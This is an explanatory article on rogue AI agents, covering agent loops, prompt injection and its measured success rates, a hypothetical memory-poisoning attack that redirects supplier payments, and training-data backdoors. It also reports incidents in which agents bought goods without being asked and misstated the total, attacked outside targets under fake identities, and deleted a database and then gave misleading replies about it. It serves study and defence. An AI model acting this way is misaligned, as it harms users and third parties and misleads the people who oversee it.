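# Rogue AI agents: how they depart from intended behaviour and why they are hard to contain and stop

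## What an AI agent is and what makes one rogue

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts towards a goal instead of only producing text. Its tools may let it run commands on a computer, browse the web, send email or move money. People use agents to write software, book restaurants, answer customers and look after company data. An agent goes rogue when it acts outside what the people responsible for it intended and authorised. An attacker may have taken it over, a software update may have changed it, or it may have reasoned badly without any outside interference. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restraining agents, lists cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes, deleted live company databases and attacked other organisations' infrastructure.

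An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University, that it could blackmail, threaten and hack him. Most people were not too worried, according to an essay in Fortune (2026), because they knew the chatbot couldn't do any of it. An agent with a browser and a set of passwords could act on such threats.

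### The agent loop and its parts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents use the same basic cycle. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles one long text, the context, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control then goes back to the user.

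A single request can set off hundreds of these rounds. A coding agent's main product is the set of files it changes along the way. Its closing message only describes those changes, and the description may be wrong.

Each part of this arrangement can fail. The model may misread a page or output the wrong command. The harness may mishandle the text. Every model has a limit on how much it can read at once, and when a Codex session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, so any instruction left out of that version would be lost. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, and an agent can treat a false note from one session as fact in another. Bolin explains that in Codex the sandbox (a walled-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) covers only the built-in command tool, and that tools from outside suppliers have to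 enforce their own limits. Those suppliers can also change the list of tools during a conversation. The agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, access tokens and saved payment cards that determine which of its requests will succeed, often belong to a person whose rights are much wider than the task needs.

An agent involves several parties. The developer makes the model or the harness. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its permissions, and the user gives it tasks. An affected third party is anyone else whose systems, money or time the agent touches. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a programmer who installs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both operator and user. Each party can see little of what the others do. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a company hosting a model logs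 every call to it but cannot see what the agent then does, while the person harmed sees the harm but does not know which account is behind it.

### Intended behaviour

An agent's intended behaviour is what its operator and user asked it to do, as long as they were entitled to authorise it. This includes the literal instruction, the purpose behind it and the permission that came with it, which are usually consistent with each other.

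But an agent can follow its instructions and stay within its permissions without serving the purpose behind them. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that instructs an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. It has followed the instruction exactly, and it may well have used only the messaging tool it was allowed to use. But the company presumably wanted customers who were content to stay, so the agent has not achieved the instruction's purpose.

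The user's purpose has to be something the agent could have inferred from the request and its context. If a user asks an agent to delete a file but names the wrong one, an agent that deletes the named file defeats the user's purpose, but it would be odd to call it rogue. Tiffany and colleagues treat such a deletion as within the scope of the request and leave catching users' mistakes to a separate check.

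Whether an agent is permitted to take an action depends heavily on its task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent with a tool that sends money. Calling that tool is right if the user has asked the agent to refund whoever paid them last week, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed list of good and bad actions therefore cannot determine what is permitted. Even in the refund case, the correct call depends on what the agent has learned so far, because it has to read the transaction history to find the payee and the amount. Permission has to be judged over the whole sequence of steps.

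An agent can also have access to data without having permission to use it. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security company, describes a fictional agent, Indexer, whose job is to catalogue documents from approved repositories. Its credentials also open the wider document store. After reading a planted memo in favour of "broader coverage", Indexer starts following links to files outside the approved set. Every read succeeds and no access rule forbids it, but nobody had authorised Indexer to read those files.

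The definition includes the words "entitled to authorise" because users and operators can only grant permissions that are theirs to give. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily barred Perplexity, an AI company, from using its Comet agent to make purchases on Amazon, according to the OECD's *US Court Blocks Perplexity AI's Shopping Bots on Amazon* (2026). Amazon said that the agent was shopping on users' behalf but without Amazon's consent, and that Perplexity had ignored its requests to stop. A temporary order settles little, but the court was at least willing to consider that a customer's permission is not enough to let an agent shop on another company's site.

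A rogue agent is one whose actions fall outside what its operator and user intended and were entitled to authorise, whatever the cause and whether or not the agent has a goal of its own. Tiffany and colleagues define "rogue actions" similarly, as tool calls that diverge from the user's intent, with or without an attacker. They concede that, in general, no formal rule will allow every appropriate sequence of tool calls and block all others, because some judgements depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Some cases will always need a person to decide them.

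### Three causes

In a compromise, someone has altered the agent's instructions, memory, tools, credentials or training. The main route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. A faulty update is a change to the model, harness, tools or settings that has unintended effects on the agent's behaviour. Flawed reasoning is a failure of the agent's own judgement, with no attacker and no recent change. As an example, Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message during a search, looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

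The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Chocron and colleagues describe a price-monitoring agent that floods another company's server with requests because someone misconfigured it. If the agent was misconfigured from the start, there was no update, but the case still fits best with faulty updates because the fault lies in a setting. Causes can also combine, as when an update removes a check and an attacker exploits its absence.

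An earlier scheme, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2024, divided rogue AI into malicious, accidental and subverted. "Subverted" corresponds roughly to compromise. "Accidental" covers both human error, such as misconfiguration, and the limits of the technology, although the two need different remedies. An operator can often undo a bad update by going back to the previous version, but that doesn't help if the agent has always reasoned badly about some kind of situation.

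### Hard cases

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a week that the columnist Geoffrey Fowler spent with Operator, an early web-browsing agent that OpenAI has since folded into ChatGPT. Fowler asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than the $68 he was already paying. The agent made a mistake, but it was not rogue, because it did only what Fowler had asked. If it had gone on to switch his contract because of the misreading, it would have done something nobody had authorised.

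Something like that happened when Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ...". He gave it an address and logged it in to grocery delivery services where he had credit cards on file. Operator found a dozen for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs there to check the final price. It moved to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. The agent had bought eggs priced at $13.19, and a tip, a priority fee, delivery, service charges and a bag brought the bill to $31.43. Operator then misreported the total as $19.68.

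The agent was asked to find eggs, not to buy them. A person who asks about eggs for delivery probably wants eggs at some point, but the agent served even that purpose poorly, buying eggs at more than twice the price of those it had already found. OpenAI's own rules required it to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, but it used the saved cards without it. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that the user had asked for a price comparison and had not authorised the transaction, while the database's automatic classification lists the cause as unintentional, under lack of capability or robustness. These entries are compatible, because an agent can spend money without permission through clumsiness alone.

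An agent that obeys its user can still be rogue. Suppose a stranger talks a shop's customer-service agent into reading out a customer's address. The agent has done what its user wanted, but it has gone outside its authorisation, because the stranger had no right to the address and the shop had not granted one.

Suppose a fraudster sets up an agent to run romance scams. Strictly, the definition applies here too, because nobody is entitled to authorise fraud, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, includes agents run by an adversary in its "rogue agents" category. But "misuse" seems the better word, because the agent is doing what the person running it wants. Trend Micro likewise describes the AI in its own "malicious" category as doing what it was designed to do. Misuse also poses a different practical problem. Chocron and colleagues separate benign operators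 from malicious ones because a malicious operator will work to prevent anyone from tracing the agent, and a careless one will not.

An agent that merely refuses a task is not rogue, because it has done nothing unauthorised. An agent that declines to draft a scam email disobeys its user, but the user could not authorise the fraud. An agent that declines a proper task has malfunctioned, perhaps seriously, but it has not exceeded its permission. Tiffany and colleagues make this distinction for their own software, which blocks unauthorised tool calls but does nothing about an agent that stops working. If an agent refuses an order to stop and carries on, its permission has lapsed and each further step is unauthorised. If it refuses a bad order and then writes to the police about its user, it needs separate permission to send the letter.

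The most contested case is an agent that is told to hack and hacks the wrong target. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately left them connected to the internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, across 122 runs with seven models, the institute identified 19 actions outside the test's scope, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent invented online identities and pressed a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

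The agents were told to attack software, so the literal instruction partly excuses what they did, especially since the institute had misconfigured some of the prompts. The institute could authorise attacks on its own test machines, but no wording of the prompt could have given the agents permission to attack a stranger's project. In some runs the agents also exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which is hard to blame on the wording.

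### OWASP's "Rogue Agents" and the narrower sense

The closest thing the security industry has to a standard definition of a rogue agent comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for agentic applications, with input from over 100 researchers and practitioners, and the tenth item, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents" (OWASP, 2025). John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives a one-sentence definition in *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation from January 2026. It says that "compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals" and that they collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows, like insider threats (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The slide is still labelled "Release Candidate", but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* prints the same sentence.

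Other versions differ from this one. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to "compromised or misaligned agents" that act maliciously while looking legitimate. *The Agent Incident Registry* uses a broader test, which is harmful or deceptive behaviour outside an agent's intended function or authorised scope. The difference between "malicious" and "misaligned" matters because a misaligned agent works towards something other than what people wanted, which it can do without any ill will.

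OWASP's own people are inconsistent on the same point. On a later slide, Sotiropoulos describes a rogue agent as "misaligned or compromised" and lists the causes as repeated injections, behavioural drift or compromised components. The example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses about it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses the same incident to illustrate "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Neither account mentions an attacker, and "malicious" is a poor description of what Sotiropoulos calls a hallucinated maintenance task, so the example fits the later slide's wording better than the headline sentence.

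Many people who worry about advanced AI use "rogue" more narrowly, for a system that pursues goals of its own. Chocron and colleagues place rogue or misaligned systems, whose effective objectives diverge from their assigned mission, at the far end of a range of unintended failures. Their example is the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Fowler's eggs would not qualify, and by Sotiropoulos's account the Replit deletion probably would not either. ASI10 is much broader. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary, includes an agent that is told to cut costs and deletes the production backups because that saves the most. That agent pursues the operator's own goal, but without the limits any employee would have assumed.

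ASI10 is in one respect narrower than a definition based on authorisation. Snyk explains that it covers the loss of reliable behaviour once an agent has begun to drift, and leaves the initial intrusion to other items on the list. An agent that obeys one planted instruction and then returns to normal would therefore fall mainly under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", whereas a definition based on authorisation would count it as rogue for as long as it acted on that instruction. In practice, the categories overlap so much that this difference rarely matters. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigns OWASP's ten codes 964 times across 451 records, an average of more than two per record.

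### The dispute over the word

Some critics would drop the word "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the agents' behaviour in the British tests was an old machine-learning problem in a new setting. Systems have long found shortcuts that meet the stated goal but violate the designers' intent, which researchers call reward hacking. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. She thinks describing this as an AI going rogue risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible.

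The journalist Eoin Higgins objects to the word "rogue" in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) because it "implies *independently* deciding to do something that was prohibited". Higgins was responding to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents, stuck on routine data collection, had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. In Higgins's reading of the evidence, OpenAI had not restricted the agents from doing so, and Higgins argues that calling them rogue lets the company shift responsibility to its software. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), similarly calls the word another unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines, but still describes the agents' actions as "unauthorized".

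Calling an agent "rogue" can mean only that it acted outside its authorisation, with no claim about motive, just as the term "rogue wave" implies no intention. Software far simpler than a language model, which nobody would credit with motives, can also act this way. In 2012, a botched deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital left one server running dormant code from 2003. The system placed trades that nobody had planned and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, with no attacker involved. Snyk describes the incident as a forerunner of the rogue agent.

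Higgins's argument is also weak where it treats the lack of a ban as permission. If OpenAI failed to forbid its agents to break into government databases, that counts against the company, but it does not make the intrusion authorised, because OpenAI had no right to grant access to those databases. Higgins also suggests that OpenAI wanted to see whether its agents would break in, but the article's evidence is mostly the absence of a ban and could as easily point to carelessness.

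The critics have a better case about the word's effect on the public. Readers of a headline that "AI agents went rogue" don't learn that the British institute had switched off the developers' safety filters and had no purpose-built monitoring to watch the tests live. But Mitchell's formula is also incomplete, because better instructions may not remove the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers keep taking routes their operators had not authorised when those routes look useful, and that the companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent this but have not managed to.

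Defining the term by authorisation also draws attention to what people did, which the critics ought to like. To say that an agent exceeded its authorisation, one has to say who could have authorised the act, what they did authorise and what access they left open. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants a system of accountability for what agents do for the same reason: "They're created by humans and they're tasked by humans".

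## Agents compromised by an attacker

An outsider can redirect an agent by changing the text it reads, the notes it keeps between sessions, the tools it runs, the credentials it uses or its model's training data. The text is the easiest to reach, because an attacker can leave instructions where an agent will read them without breaking into any system. This is called prompt injection. The instructions can also arrive in a message from another agent.

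### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. The harness labels which parts come from the operator, the user and outside documents, but the labels are part of the same stream. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's and user's words than to a web page's, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces.

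Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Early websites pasted a visitor's words into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers now send the command and the visitor's words separately, and the database never executes the words. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

A developer can't simply train the model to ignore all instructions it finds in documents, because users often want the agent to follow them. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list. The agent has to follow the list, but it is hard for it to tell the user's items from one that somebody else added. They designed their software on the assumption that models cannot reliably resist prompt injection, so the model that writes its rules never sees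 outside content. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Even so, some models have become much harder to hijack this way. The best figures come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety document that Anthropic published with the model in July. Anthropic built the main test with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Attackers given a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and those given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, released in May, the rates were 0.5% and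 5.5%.

The Decoder reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of situations, the result would still be compatible with Opus 5 being vulnerable in about 2.3% of situations.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports on tests Anthropic ran in February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a graphical interface, with the model reasoning at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries. That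 the rate reached only 78.6% after 200 suggests that some scenarios resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in a particular deployment.

Results from a fixed set of attacks are also weak evidence of how a model would withstand an attacker who studies it and adapts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards.

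Most of these numbers are for one company's models. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026, OpenAI had published only one injection score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on its connectors to outside services, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. A low rate for Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence about agents in general. It is also less reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages, because an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

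### The confused deputy

A successful injection is dangerous because the agent acts with somebody else's permissions. The classic account of this kind of failure, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code for the machine, had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

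The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He favours solving this with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

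Agents are in much the same position as the compiler. An agent that reads a stranger's email while logged in to its user's bank can follow instructions in the email to use the account, and the bank sees a valid login. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's essay, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the solution.

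The analogy applies less well to the solution. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, one model processes text from every source and bases every request on the mixture. Capabilities would still help, because an agent with no access to the payment system can't pay anyone. But an attacker may still persuade an agent with a legitimate capability for refunds to refund the wrong person.

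In Hardy's confused deputy example, the person who caused the harm was also a user of the compiler, whereas someone who plants text on a web page needs no account with the agent's operator. The compiler itself was unchanged afterwards, but an attacker who reaches an agent's memory or software leaves the agent altered. An attacker who steals a password may be able to act directly, without using an agent.

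### What a restart removes

Restarting an agent means closing its session and opening a new one with an empty context. This clears injected text but does not repair the other changes.

| What the attacker alters | How long the change lasts | Does a restart remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Until the session ends | Yes, unless the agent reads the same text again or has saved something from it |
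| Stored memory | Until someone deletes the false entry | No, because the harness loads it again |
| A tool or software component | Until someone installs a clean version | No |
| Control of credentials | Until they expire or someone revokes them | No |
| Training data, and through it the model | As long as the model is in use, and possibly through further training | No |

*AgentDoG* (2026), a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, distinguishes three ways to attack an agent through its tools. An attacker can tamper with a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. The tool itself can be malicious and cause damage even when the model's decision to call it was sensible. Or a legitimate tool can return corrupted output, which amounts to prompt injection through a source the agent has reason to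 trust. If the attacker tampers with a component before its supplier distributes it, the attack is a supply-chain compromise, and one change can reach everyone who installs the component.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can act as the agent while the agent itself does nothing unusual. Stealing an employee's credentials instead lets the attacker give the agent orders that appear to come from that employee. The agent then does what its apparent user wants, although nobody entitled to authorise the work has done so.

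Of the changes an attacker can make, poisoned training data is the hardest to detect. The attacker plants examples that teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Such a model can pass ordinary tests, and an operator who finds the backdoor can do little except switch to another model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow, so the attacker needs to control a smaller share of the data in larger training sets. The paper did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and it suggests that continued training on clean data may eventually remove some of them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger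 and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through later safety training. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a trainer adds clean, contrasting examples, so testing the poisoned examples alone can badly underestimate the danger they pose.

### A false rule in memory

Here is an invented example of memory poisoning. A furniture maker uses an agent to handle supplier paperwork and pay invoices. On a Monday, an employee asks it to summarise a folder of supplier documents. One is a forgery, with a notice deep in its terms and conditions that Norwood Timber, one of the company's real suppliers, has changed banks. The notice includes a new account number to keep on file for future payments.

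The agent writes an accurate summary and pays nobody. But its harness lets it save facts that may be useful later, and it saves a one-line note with Norwood's "new" account number. On Tuesday the employee realises the document is fake and deletes it. The agent restarts every night that week.

The following Monday, a different employee asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. The harness loads the saved notes together with the standing instructions, and the agent pays a genuine Norwood invoice into the attacker's account. A filter that checked every document the agent opened that day would miss the attack, because all the invoices are real.

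The attack was over within seconds on the first Monday, and the attacker did nothing more. The rogue behaviour continues because the agent saved the note, and the agent will misdirect every payment to Norwood until someone deletes it. Deleting the forged document on Tuesday didn't stop this, because the false rule was already in the note.

The distinction affects what the company has to do. Someone investigating the payment would look for an intrusion on the second Monday and find none. After tracing the forgery, they would still have to find the note and check every payment the agent had made since saving it. This would be much easier if the harness recorded where each note came from, because the company could then delete every note that came from the forged document. Without that record, the note looks like any other fact the agent has saved.

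An attack can also produce no rogue behaviour. The agent would not have acted on the note if Norwood had sent no invoice, or if an employee had corrected the account number first.

### Documented cases

The tampering with Amazon Q in July 2025 was an attack of that kind. Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that programmers can install as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the system that builds the extension had wider permissions than it should have. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and AWS's release process included the malicious code automatically.

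The planted code instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release to 17 July. Security researchers reported the problem on 23 July, when AWS had been distributing the tampered version for six days.

The code never ran, because it contained a syntax error. The hacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about AWS's security, SC Media reported. That is consistent with AWS's finding, though nobody outside can check the motive. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that, according to AWS, no customers lost data. This was lucky, because AWS's release checks had let the code through. AWS revoked the credentials and withdrew the version. It also told customers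 to update, because the malicious code remained in existing installations and restarting the editor would not have removed it.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) records that in April 2026 a code change co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus brought a malicious package into an autonomous cryptocurrency-trading agent. The package, which the entry links to a North Korean group, enabled the theft of cryptocurrency and sensitive data. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution.

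The largest case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several rounds of interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

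On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. They took 233 million XRP within four minutes, then bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Binance said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

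According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, the first engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Landymore blames "vibe coding", or having AI write one's software, because the engineer had set out to install an AI coding tool. This seems a stretch, since the same trick would have worked on someone who wanted a text editor.

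Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the step on 20 October the new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that the theft stands out because of the AI that Binance had, not any AI the attackers had. Segal considers the other steps classical: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software. None of them required an AI model. Segal also called the theft the first large incident in which the public record gives any reason to ask what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

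Segal's reading fits Binance's timeline, but "hijacked AI tool" can describe different failures. The attackers may have planted instructions in something the tool read, or they may have given it orders from an employee's computer, so that they appeared to be its rightful user. Better resistance to prompt injection would help only in the first case. In the second, Binance would have needed to detect the impostor or limit what the tool could do for that employee.

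## Faulty updates and configuration changes

An agent can start behaving differently overnight without an attacker being involved, even when the same user gives it the same task. The user thinks of it as one agent, but it consists of a model, a harness, a set of tools and a company's servers, and different people can change each of these without telling the user or each other.

### What can change

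Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Even if the weights stay the same, someone can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts ahead of every conversation. The supplier of a tool can change what the tool returns. Engineers who run the model on their company's servers can introduce a bug that corrupts its output. An operator can also change a setting, for example to let a coding agent run commands without asking first. The agent is no more likely to propose a bad command than before, but nobody gets the chance to refuse it.

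Adding something meant to help an agent can also make it behave unsafely. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, 2026) compared agents with and without "skills", which are reusable procedures for planning tasks and using tools, and found that adding harmless skills could lead an agent to take unsafe actions. In 24 of 50 unsafe runs, the agent failed to achieve the harmful objective, so a test that checked only for completed harm would have missed them.

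Many faulty updates make an agent worse at its job without making it rogue. Companies' own accounts of faulty updates mostly describe lower-quality or offensive text, but they are the best evidence of how a bad change gets past a developer's checks.

### Why ordinary tests miss bad changes

Programmers usually catch bad updates with regression tests, which rerun a set of inputs with known correct outputs after every change. In ordinary software, a new failure normally means that the change broke something. But a language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same test can pass once and then fail even though nobody has changed the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting such systems, favours tracking groups of closely related tests, because a single test is too noisy and an overall average can hide a serious decline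 on one kind of task.

*AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updated the model. A hundred test tickets would easily reveal a drop that large. But a tester would need about 1,350 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 93% to 90%, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Rare dangerous actions are even harder to catch. An agent that does something unauthorised in one task out of a thousand has a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without doing it once.

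Testers of ordinary software can concentrate on the parts near an edit, because a change to the invoicing code shouldn't affect the login page. A model uses the same weights and context for everything it does, so an instruction meant to shorten its answers can also make its code worse, and testers have no obvious way to narrow down what to test.

Chance can produce false alarms too. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a safe-encoding test the next. The paper suggested that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, which may be right, but a single failure could easily be due to chance.

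### Cases from chatbots and coding agents

The developers took between 16 hours and about five weeks to reverse or fix these eight changes.

| System | What changed | Went live | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Model weights | 24–25 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April and took about a day |
| Grok on X | Instructions supplied by surrounding software | 7 July 2025 | 8 July, after 16 hours |
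| Claude | Routing of requests to servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with the rollout continuing afterwards |
| Claude | Server configuration | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Claude | Code that selects each word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September, depending on the model |
| Claude Code | Default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude Code | Handling of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
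| Claude Code | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

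The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback and released it. Two days after the rollout finished, it was clear that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap, then restored the previous model.

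This failure occurred in a chat system, but developers could make the same mistake by training an agent on users' approval. An agent with tools might then carry out the impulsive action instead of encouraging it.

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that replies publicly to posts on the social network X, published antisemitic posts. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that unexpectedly brought back a set of retired instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI also said the fault made Grok "susceptible" to existing posts, including extremist ones, and was independent of the underlying model, as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish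 the new system prompt.

Grok was closer to an agent than ChatGPT was in the GPT-4o case, because its output went straight to the public. An update alone let strangers' text influence the system far more than its developers intended, so the fault also resembles prompt injection.

Anthropic's 2025 report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, not in the model's weights. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious syntax errors in code. The third appeared when engineers removed an old workaround for a problem they thought they had fixed. The workaround had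 been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs sent at least one message to the wrong kind of server for about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent also has more chances than a chatbot to act on a corrupted word, because each task takes many requests.

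The clearest case involving an agent is from 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

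The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in the final answer. Anthropic found no problem in weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set it ran later showed a 3% drop.

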